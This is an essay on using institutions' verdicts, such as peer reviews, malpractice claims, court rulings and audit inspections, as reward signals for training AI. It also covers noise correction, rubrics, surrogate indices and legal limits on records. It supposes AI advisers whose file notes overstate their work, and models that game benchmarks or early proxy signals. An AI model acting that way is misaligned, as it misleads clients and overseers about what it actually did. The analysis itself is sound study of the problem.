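Suppose an AI system advises a tenant who faces eviction, then records in a file note that it explained the appeal deadline and that the tenant understood. In fact, it mentioned the deadline once, in the middle of a long message, and the tenant missed it. A peer reviewer who reads only the note would give the system full marks. Training on such reviews would improve the notes, which has some value because the next adviser will rely on them, but it would do much less to improve the system's conversations with tenants.

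The same would happen with a medical model that records asking about allergies when it didn't, or an auditing model that reports comparing 60 invoices when it compared 10. Unlike GPT-5 in the experiment with invented papers, these models wouldn't need to start out dishonest. If some of their notes overstated the work by accident and reviewers preferred those notes, training would make overstatement more common.

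Reviewers could ask for more than the write-up. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes that authors submit the logs, results and evaluation code from their main experiments, and that reviewers rate whether these match the paper. An AI system's work is easier to check this way than a person's, because its developer can save every message and every file it opens without relying on the system's own account. With the transcript of the tenant's conversation, a reviewer would see how badly the system had explained the deadline, but she would still have to check whether the deadline was right.

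Radiologists in RADPEER repeat the central part of the work by rereading the old scan, so their verdicts are a more promising reward for a model that interprets scans than a review of its written reports would be. But they normally reread it while looking at the patient's new scan. If the new scan shows a large tumour, a faint shadow on the old one may look like something anybody should have noticed, so the verdict may partly depend on what happened later. A developer could avoid this by giving the old scan to several radiologists who haven't seen the new one, but would then be paying for new expert labels instead of using existing verdicts.

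## Can the signals be corrected or combined?

If several radiologists reread the same scans, the developer also learns how often they disagree. That gives a rough idea of how often they are wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers.

### Measuring error by judging cases twice

Suppose two panels of lawyers separately grade the same legal memos as good or bad. Each panel misjudges a share e of the good memos and the same share of the bad ones, and one panel's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. The panels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

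a = (1 − e)² + e²

With equal error rates, J is 1 − 2e, and substituting this into the first equation gives

J = √(2a − 1)

Panels that agree on 80% of the memos therefore have a J of √0.6, or about 0.77, and each panel is wrong about 11% of the time.

The estimate fails if the panels make the same mistakes. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) describes two hypothetical judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. They always agree, so the formula gives a J of 1 when the true value is −1. If a third judge who is always right joins them, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate. In a milder case, both panels might misjudge the same 10% of memos because they admire confident writing, and err independently on the rest. If they agree on 80% of all memos, the true J is only 0.57.

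Unequal error rates can distort the formula's estimate of J more. Suppose 90% of the memos are good, and each panel rejects 9% of the good ones but passes 60% of the bad ones. The panels again agree about 80% of the time, and the formula gives 0.78, but J is 0.31. The 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers. The formula gives 0.73 for them, while the earlier calculation, which allowed for unequal rates, gave 0.59.

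Vets face a similar problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes Hui and Walter's solution, which uses two herds with different rates of disease. In each herd, the two tests can both be positive, both be negative, or disagree in either direction. The shares of these four results add up to 100%, so each herd gives three independent numbers. The six numbers from two herds are just enough to work out six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the rate of disease in each herd.

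A developer could estimate two panels' error rates by having both grade memos by experienced lawyers and memos by trainees. The method assumes that the panels err independently and that each panel's error rates are the same for both groups, but trainees' mistakes may be easier to spot. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated four similar blood tests that tended to make the same mistakes, plus a laboratory culture that erred independently. Assuming that all five erred independently biased the estimates. Treating the culture as perfect also biased them, and using a senior panel's grades as the answer key could cause the same problem.

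Fischman points out that the law may permit either result in some cases, so two panels can disagree without either being wrong.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces each one with

corrected reward = (reward − FP) ÷ J

If a judge approves 20% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones, the reward can be corrected to 1.6 for a favourable verdict and −0.4 for an unfavourable one. Good answers then earn 1 on average and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

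On its own, this correction has no effect in GRPO, because standardising the rewards within each group cancels it out. The method therefore divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors, or uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, the correction divides every advantage by J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the correction, that penalty makes noisy training settle at a lower level. However, the correction also strengthens the effect of wrong verdicts, because it can't identify them.

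The researchers tested the correction on mathematics and code. They first measured a reward model's error rates on a fifth of the training questions, using answers they knew to be right or wrong. One reward model rejected 39% of correct answers to school maths problems. Correcting for this raised a small Llama model's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. With a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised one model's score by 1.5 points and another's by 0.1. When the researchers added errors themselves, at rates of 30% and 40%, the correction recovered only about a quarter of the points Qwen3-4B had lost on a harder maths benchmark.

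Applying this correction to an institution's signals would require a set of cases whose true quality is known. By the paper's formula, estimating a J of 0.45 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,080 good pieces of work and 1,080 bad ones. The correction also becomes erratic when J is small. For malpractice claims, with a J of 0.019, a plan that draws no claim would receive a reward of about 1.05 and a plan that draws one would receive −52, so one groundless claim would outweigh the rewards for dozens of sound plans.

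The researchers used a single pair of error rates for all questions, so the correction would not account for a court that errs more often against poor litigants. The rates can also change, and Xu and colleagues warn that a checker accepts more wrong answers as the model learns to pass its checks. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed, even when it used the true error rates, if the wrong labels matched the model's common mistakes. They found no test of either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

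### Learning only from failures

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), a method by Xu and colleagues, doesn't require known error rates. It is for signals where only the failures can be trusted, such as incomplete software tests.

The model writes 16 answers, and the check labels each one a pass or a failure. Training makes the failed answers less likely and never directly rewards a pass. The push against a failed answer weakens once that answer is less likely than it was under the original model. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the 16 answers that passed. If 12 fail, each failure gets a quarter of the full push. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them, since discouraging every answer wouldn't show what it should write instead.

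The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of tries. The programs come from CodeContests, and the puzzles are logic problems:

| Training | Programs, 1 try | Programs, 16 tries | Programs, 512 tries | Puzzles, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% | 74.4% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% | 79.4% |

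NOPO preserved more variety, so the model solved more problems when it had many tries. GRPO was much better on the first try, which is usually the only one that matters to a client, since somebody would still have to pick the right legal memo out of 16.

These models were trained and evaluated on the same problems, although training used only the public tests and the final scoring also used hidden ones. On new problems from CodeForces, NOPO still solved more, 32.1% in 16 tries compared with 24.6% for GRPO. Its advantage nearly disappeared on olympiad mathematics, where the check caught only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

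In each of these experiments, at least 95.8% of the failures were real, but only about 82% of the paid malpractice claims in the 2006 study of closed claims involved an error. Almost one payment in five would therefore train a model to avoid sound care.

Reversals are unsuitable as rewards without the opinions that explain them, because a developer would have to discard those that followed a pardon, a change in the law or new evidence. The remaining reversals would be more trustworthy, especially where the appeals panel decided a question of law for itself, but they would still reflect the panel's own leanings.

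Of these signals, audit deficiencies are probably the most like a failed software test, because anyone with the audit file can see that the auditor checked too few invoices, even if the accounts are correct. But an inspector judges one audit, not 16 versions of it, so NOPO would still need an automatic check that recognises the same deficiency in new work.

### Paying for a random sample

None of these corrections helps with cases that never receive a verdict. To fix that, a developer can pay experts to review randomly chosen cases, whether or not anyone has complained.

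Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 treatment plans a year, and the developer draws 1,000 at random. Two doctors review each plan separately, without knowing how the patient did, whether anyone complained or who wrote the plan. They disagree on 20% of the plans, and a third doctor settles those. If a review takes 1.6 hours, as it did in the 2006 study, a doctor costs $200 an hour and administration adds 20%, the annual cost is

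2,200 reviews × 1.6 hours × $200 × 1.2 = $844,800

The reviews cost about $8.45 for each plan the system writes. If 5% of the plans are careless, the sample will contain about 50 careless plans, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The paired reviews also show how often the doctors agree.

Using such reviews directly as rewards would cost far more, about $13.5 million to review 16 plans for each of 1,000 patients. It would make more sense to use the reviews to check a reward model or to estimate the error rates needed for noise correction.

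The sample can include a larger share of the high-risk plans without distorting the estimate. If the developer reviews one in 20 high-risk plans and one in 200 of the others, each reviewed high-risk plan counts as 20 plans in the estimate, and each of the others counts as 200. As with audit inspections, the model must not be able to tell which plans will be in the sample.

Language models could do some of the reviewing, but agreement among them would be weak evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding any number of similar models would raise this only to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 people 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges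 of the same average accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the models and independent judges. A developer who sent doctors only the plans on which AI reviewers disagreed would miss the mistakes that all the reviewers made.

Blind random review removes selective labels and most outcome bias, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the doctors share or reveal what the system left out of the file. Fischman lists common objections to surveys that ask judges to decide cases on paper: the judges don't hear both sides argue, don't have to write an opinion, and make decisions that affect nobody. The reviewers also need an employer with no stake in a good result, which the reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals don't have.

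### Using the reasons

A developer can get more from existing verdicts by using the explanations that come with them. Suppose an appeals court reverses because the trial judge never asked whether the client knew of its right to cancel when it sent the friendly emails. The reversal alone gives one bit of information about one judgment, but the reason gives a criterion, "asks whether the party knew of the right it gave up", which a grader can apply to 16 new drafts on waiver. LEGIT's issue trees and VERA-8B's rulebook work roughly this way.

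Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard turned the experts' explanations into four weighted criteria and, as a useful safeguard, checked the resulting scores against expert grades before using them for training. They then combined these scores with an automatic measure of whether a search had found the right documents. Under this combined reward, 44% of groups contained answers with different scores, compared with 6.5% under a pass/fail reward, so far more groups gave GRPO a training signal.

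Review reports and inspection findings could supply criteria in the same way. For example, "the experiment has no control group" applies to many papers, and "the auditor didn't test the controls over prices" applies to many audits. The criteria will still be incomplete, because courts discuss only the arguments that lawyers raise and inspectors write up only what they find.

Wrong criteria do more harm than missing ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the criteria in a rubric cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it only gradually. An institution's biases can easily become criteria. Suppose some asylum judges disbelieve anyone who can't give exact dates, although frightened people often misremember them. A rubric drawn from their opinions would reward a model for rejecting all such applicants, including those whose cases a more sympathetic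 judge would have heard. Checking the rubric against more opinions by the same judges would only confirm it. But a written criterion is easier to find and delete than a preference hidden inside a reward model.

Relying on reasons alone also means that results can't prove the experts wrong. Irregular heartbeats can kill, so doctors in the 1980s had a sensible reason to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1989 and 1992, found that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths, as *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* recounts. A rubric based on doctors' explanations from before the trial would have rewarded prescribing the drugs.

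### Early signs and later outcomes

The irregular heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Some surrogates work, and *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as an example. Lowering it doesn't make patients feel better, but trials have shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes. In another trial described in the critical care review, a drug for severe sepsis helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours, but more of the patients given it died. A model rewarded for ending shock would have learned to use the drug despite those deaths.

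Economists try to reduce this risk with a surrogate index, which combines several early signs into a prediction of the final outcome. For a tax opinion, the signs might be whether a second adviser objects, whether the client's auditor accepts the opinion and whether the tax authority asks questions. The developer would use old cases to learn how well these signs predicted court rulings, then base the reward for new opinions on the predicted ruling instead of waiting five years for the actual one.

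*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the usual method. In the tax example, they are:

- No hidden differences separate the clients who get the new kind of opinion from those who get the old kind.
- The new way of writing opinions affects rulings only through the early signs.
- The signs predict rulings as well for the new opinions as they did in the old cases.

Training can undermine the last two. A model could learn to leave out an awkward fact, which would satisfy the auditor but later lose the case. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar result in business, where a change can increase customers' activity at first but drive more of them away in the long term. Rewarding early steps for a predicted result would also remove the protection that MONA's step-by-step approval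 provides.

Companies have had some success with the surrogate index because they can check its estimates against long-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. Maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice, but after the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates of long-term effects that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that the speed of shorter tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of longer ones.

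Those companies ran randomised experiments and saw the final outcomes within months or a few years. A developer of a tax model would have to keep comparing predictions with rulings as they arrived, and would be slow to discover that the model had learned to improve the signs without improving the advice. Hospital deaths within 30 days are known much sooner than tax rulings, so a surrogate for them would be easier to check and correct.

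### Keeping verdicts for testing

A developer can also keep the verdicts out of training and use them only as a test. For example, the model could learn from rubrics and then advise on 400 tax disputes that courts have already decided. Its score would be the share of disputes in which its advice matched the ruling. Since the model never receives a reward from these rulings, training can't teach it to exploit the courts' mistakes. Random errors also matter less, because the developer needs only one average from the test, not a separate reward for every answer.

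This protection weakens each time the developer uses the test to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of the model would each match 70% of rulings in the long run. On 400 cases, chance typically moves a score by about 2.3 points. If chance affects each version separately, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, although it is no better than the others. If some versions also write in a way that the courts wrongly favour, the winner will probably be one of them. If the developer builds the next 20 versions from that winner and repeats the process, the developer is using the test as a reward.

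*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that keeping the test cases secret doesn't prevent this, because the scores reveal information about the cases. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, researchers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, and that its organisers acknowledged the risk. AI can speed up the process. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that language models searching for better programs fitted them to the benchmark without being asked to.

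In practice, the damage has often been smaller than the theory allows. A study of more than 100 contests on the machine learning site Kaggle found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of public scores. Models scored 3% to 15% lower on newly collected versions of two popular image tests, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

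These studies are reassuring about luck, which a fresh set of cases exposes, but less so about bias. If a developer has selected models that match the courts' biases, those models will score well again on new rulings from the same courts. Courts and hospitals produce new verdicts every year, so a developer can reserve each year's verdicts for a single final test. But detecting a shared bias requires a different kind of evidence from that used in training. For example, a developer could test a medical model trained on doctors' reviews in a randomised trial that measures how many patients survive.

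## May the records be used, and how would training on them change the institutions?

All of these methods need records, and the law prevents developers from getting many of the most informative ones. When a patient dies unexpectedly, for example, the hospital's doctors may meet to work out what went wrong, but a developer usually can't get their conclusions. Those conclusions would probably be a better training signal than a malpractice payment, because they concern the care itself and come with reasons.

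### Hospital reviews and patients' records

Nearly every US state has a law that keeps hospital peer review out of lawsuits. Section 1157 of California's Evidence Code, for example, lets a hospital refuse to hand over its review committees' records. But federal courts often don't recognise this protection in cases under federal law, and in 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. A hospital may be free to share its reviews, but giving them to an AI company could make it easier for a patient's lawyer to demand them.

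The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals and doctors send to patient safety organisations, which study errors from many providers. Lawyers can't normally obtain these reports, and people who knowingly disclose them without permission face fines. But the Act lets these organisations share versions that don't identify any patient, provider or reporter.

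A patient's ordinary medical record falls under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A hospital can give researchers identifiable records if patients agree in writing or a review board waives that requirement. It can also share a "limited data set", without names or street addresses, under a signed agreement. The rule stops applying to records once the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert finds that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A company training a commercial product may not count as doing research, so it would probably need records that the rule no longer covers.

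The AI Clinician learned from such a database, MIMIC, which covers intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, which preserves the time between treatments but makes it harder to tell which year's guidelines the doctors were following. Users must complete a course and sign an agreement not to share the records. Outcome registries hold their data under agreements with hospitals, so a developer needs the registry's permission and must follow those agreements.

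### Audits, settlements and court files

Section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls unpublished if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Section 105 makes the inspectors' documents confidential. The PCAOB does publish descriptions of deficient audits, but without naming the audited companies. A developer can read that Deloitte failed to test controls over prices, but can't see the audit file. The developer could use the published descriptions to write a rubric, but not to train a reward model on pairs of audits and verdicts.

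Settlements leave even less of a public record. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the parties can end most lawsuits by agreement without telling the court the terms, and their contract often requires confidentiality. The court file may show only that the plaintiff dropped the case, so a developer could mistake a million-dollar malpractice settlement for a win for the doctor.

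Judgments are easier to get. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) that judges' opinions have no copyright, and federal courts publish theirs free. But a developer also needs the lawyers' briefs, for which the federal courts' PACER system charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 a document. A million 30-page briefs would cost $3 million. A free archive holds copies uploaded by PACER users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive contains too few filings by people without lawyers. In England and Wales, anyone can read the National Archives' collection of judgments, but analysing it in bulk by computer requires a separate free licence.

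### France's ban on comparing judges

France limits what people may do with published judgments. Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, explaining that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or help people choose a favourable court.

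The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen objected that the law criminalises research on judges. A French study like *Refugee Roulette*, which revealed large differences between Miami's asylum judges, would be illegal if it compared judges by name.

The ban sensibly stops a developer from rewarding a model for learning a particular judge's habits, which isn't the same as learning law. But it also does harm, because it stops the developer from checking whether the rulings in the training data depend mainly on who the judge was. Removing the judges' names before training satisfies the ban but leaves their biases in the data.

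### Why people keep mistakes confidential

Suppose a nurse reports, "I gave ten times the dose because the two labels looked alike." The hospital can change the labels. If she thought the patient's lawyer might read the report, she might write only "medication event, patient monitored", and the hospital wouldn't learn about the labels. Peer-review privilege and the 2005 Act exist to encourage the first kind of report, but they also mean that an injured patient may never find out what the hospital knows.

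Training on the reports could make staff more guarded even if no lawyer saw them. Language models sometimes memorise and reproduce passages from their training data, and colleagues might recognise an unusual accident even if the passage named no one. A hospital might also use the trained model to rate its staff, including nurses whose honest reports helped to train it.

Aviation shows that people can share reports widely without revealing who wrote them. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes from pilots and others, removed the names and published many of them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

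A patient safety organisation could similarly train a model on its own computers and release it only after testing whether it reproduces reports. It could add random noise during training so that no single report has much influence, but the model then tends to learn less about rare accidents, which are often the most important. Releasing a criterion such as "checks the concentration on the label" would be safer, because it conveys the lesson without describing the nurse or the patient. This would also let developers make some use of records that hardly anyone outside the hospital now sees.

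Research conferences have had to offer similar reassurance. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, offered authors AI feedback on their papers before the submission deadline for its 2026 meeting, and promised not to store the papers or train AI on them.

### When a forecast changes the result

Even if a developer has every record it wants, using a model changes later records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. An auditor's going-concern warning does this when it scares off a company's lenders and so makes the company more likely to fail.

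They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training treats this distribution as fixed. In performative prediction, the average error is

PR(θ) = expected error of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

so changing the model also changes the cases used to judge it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the cases it produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower PR.

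Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for lawsuits. Suppose half of a law firm's cases look strong and win 70% of the time, while the rest look weak and win 30%. The firm starts using a model's forecasts and puts more work into cases with good odds. A case's true chance of winning then rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points its forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below.

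For a strong case, a forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining on the new results raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, both settle at 75%. For weak cases, both settle at 25%. The forecasts are then accurate, but partly because the firm neglected the cases that were given low forecasts.

The model could score even better by exaggerating. If it forecast 83% for strong cases and 17% for weak ones, the true chances would move to about 77% and 23%. The forecasts would be off by more than 6 points, but the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because the results would be more predictable. Retraining on past cases wouldn't teach the model to exaggerate, but reinforcement learning might if it rewarded the model for the accuracy of forecasts that people had acted on.

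Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if outcomes react only mildly to changes in the model and the error measure meets some technical conditions. Otherwise, each retrained model may keep changing the outcomes it was trained to predict. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the developer's sample appears to confirm the model's predictions while the wider population contradicts them.

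### More lawsuits, with more citations

A loop of this kind may already be starting in American courts. For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023, almost entirely because more people sued without a lawyer. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts another 29,323 for 2026 by May.

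Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. These included complaints by lawyers, so the figure doesn't show how many people without lawyers use AI.

The increase was concentrated in simpler kinds of cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and nearly absent from fields such as patents, as we would expect if AI had made complaints easier to write. But an official at the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that the research doesn't prove AI caused the increase. Consumer debt and defaults rose over the same period, which could also have brought more people to court.

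Each case also produces more paperwork now. By mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before capable AI models. In cases where everyone had a lawyer, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy found that cases took about as long as before and ended in similar ways, but this doesn't show that the rulings are as accurate as before. If judges have less time for each document, they may make more random mistakes in both directions, which would lower J while leaving the share of cases dismissed about the same.

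Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints filed without a lawyer in civil rights and certain other cases. The complaints that seemed AI-assisted, judging by their style, were more likely to come from first-time filers and cited more legal authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may have made the complaints worse, or it may have helped people with weaker cases to file.

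A reward model trained on these rulings could wrongly learn that citations have become less useful. Suppose that before AI, lawyers wrote 800 of every 1,000 complaints with many citations. Of the lawyers' complaints, 70% survived an early attempt at dismissal, compared with 40% of the rest, for an overall rate of 64%. AI then helps people without lawyers write another 1,000 complaints with many citations, and 40% of these survive. The overall rate falls to 52%, even though citations are as useful as before and judges' standards haven't changed.

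If the developer responded by training the next model to cite less, its users would file plainer complaints. Sparse citation would then become a sign of an amateur, and the following year's rulings would favor citing more. Judges may also react to the style. Courts have recently warned or sanctioned plaintiffs over false or misstated precedents in more than a dozen employment suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A judge who has caught several invented cases may read the next AI-sounding brief with more suspicion, even if all its citations are real.

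### Conferences change their rules

A court can't turn away lawsuits just because it has too many, but a conference can limit submissions. ICLR received about 60,000 papers for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah (2026) lists 20 of these papers that contained placeholders, including some that stated their results were simulated and needed to be replaced. He cautions that the placeholders don't prove AI was involved.

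STOC's committee worries that people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding the problem or the solution. For 2027, it limited each author to five submissions, required authors to give their names and made the papers public. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the video but must appear in it and give the talk themselves. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The public list still contains 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

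These rules may help the conference, but they change what its decisions measure. A rejection in 2027 could mean that the theorem was unimportant or that its author couldn't explain it. Authors who have written ten papers will probably submit their best five, so the average submission may improve. Reviewers can see who wrote each paper, which could bias them towards famous names. A developer who combined the 2026 and 2027 decisions would be mixing the results of two different tests.

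Limits on submissions can create new ways to cheat. ICLR allows each author up to 20 papers, but authors who aren't qualified to review for the conference may submit only one unless a qualified reviewer is a co-author. ICLR acknowledges that this exception gives reviewers an incentive to lend their names to work they didn't do.

The reviews may no longer be purely human. At ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban had used a language model anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, but because so many people ignored the ban, this result can't show whether AI assistance affects decisions. A developer who wants human judgments can't rely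 on the conference's policy to provide them.

Some of these changes improve the work. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback before they submit. In a survey of ICML authors who used it, 31% of respondents with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments (ICLR, 2026). However, if authors and reviewers rely on similar models, authors will mostly fix the faults those models detect. Reviewers will then find fewer faults, even if serious ones remain.

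### When the arbitrator is a model

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. It trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with help from human arbitrators, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). Outside developers would struggle to collect as many awards because they are usually private.

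The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how the system handles a case. Both parties submit documents and check the AI's summary of their arguments. The AI then analyses the evidence and drafts an award for a human arbitrator, who reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. The parties never see the draft. Both parties have to agree to use the system, and as of March 2026 it hadn't produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

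Few of the arbitration awards used for training will have been meaningfully reviewed. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award for reasons such as fraud or bias, but not normally because the arbitrator misread a contract. If arbitrators have often misread a common clause, the model could learn the misreading, and an appeals court would be unlikely to correct it.

The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party get a simulated decision on its own. It uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*. If both sides consult it, their estimates of the outcome should move closer together, so more disputes will settle. Settling would save the parties money, but the awards left for future training would come mostly from disputes in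 which a party rejected the simulated decision. A party could also try several versions of its argument and submit the one that gets the most favourable simulated decision, which amounts to optimising against a reward model by hand.

Once the system's own awards enter its training data, the human arbitrator's changes will be the main source of new information. The next model can learn from the mistakes she corrects, but any she misses will enter the training data as approved answers. A court may not notice them. A Canadian court recently set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs such as invented citations. The AAA could measure how often arbitrators miss mistakes by having them decide a random share of disputes before they see the AI's draft,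 and then comparing their decisions with the drafts.
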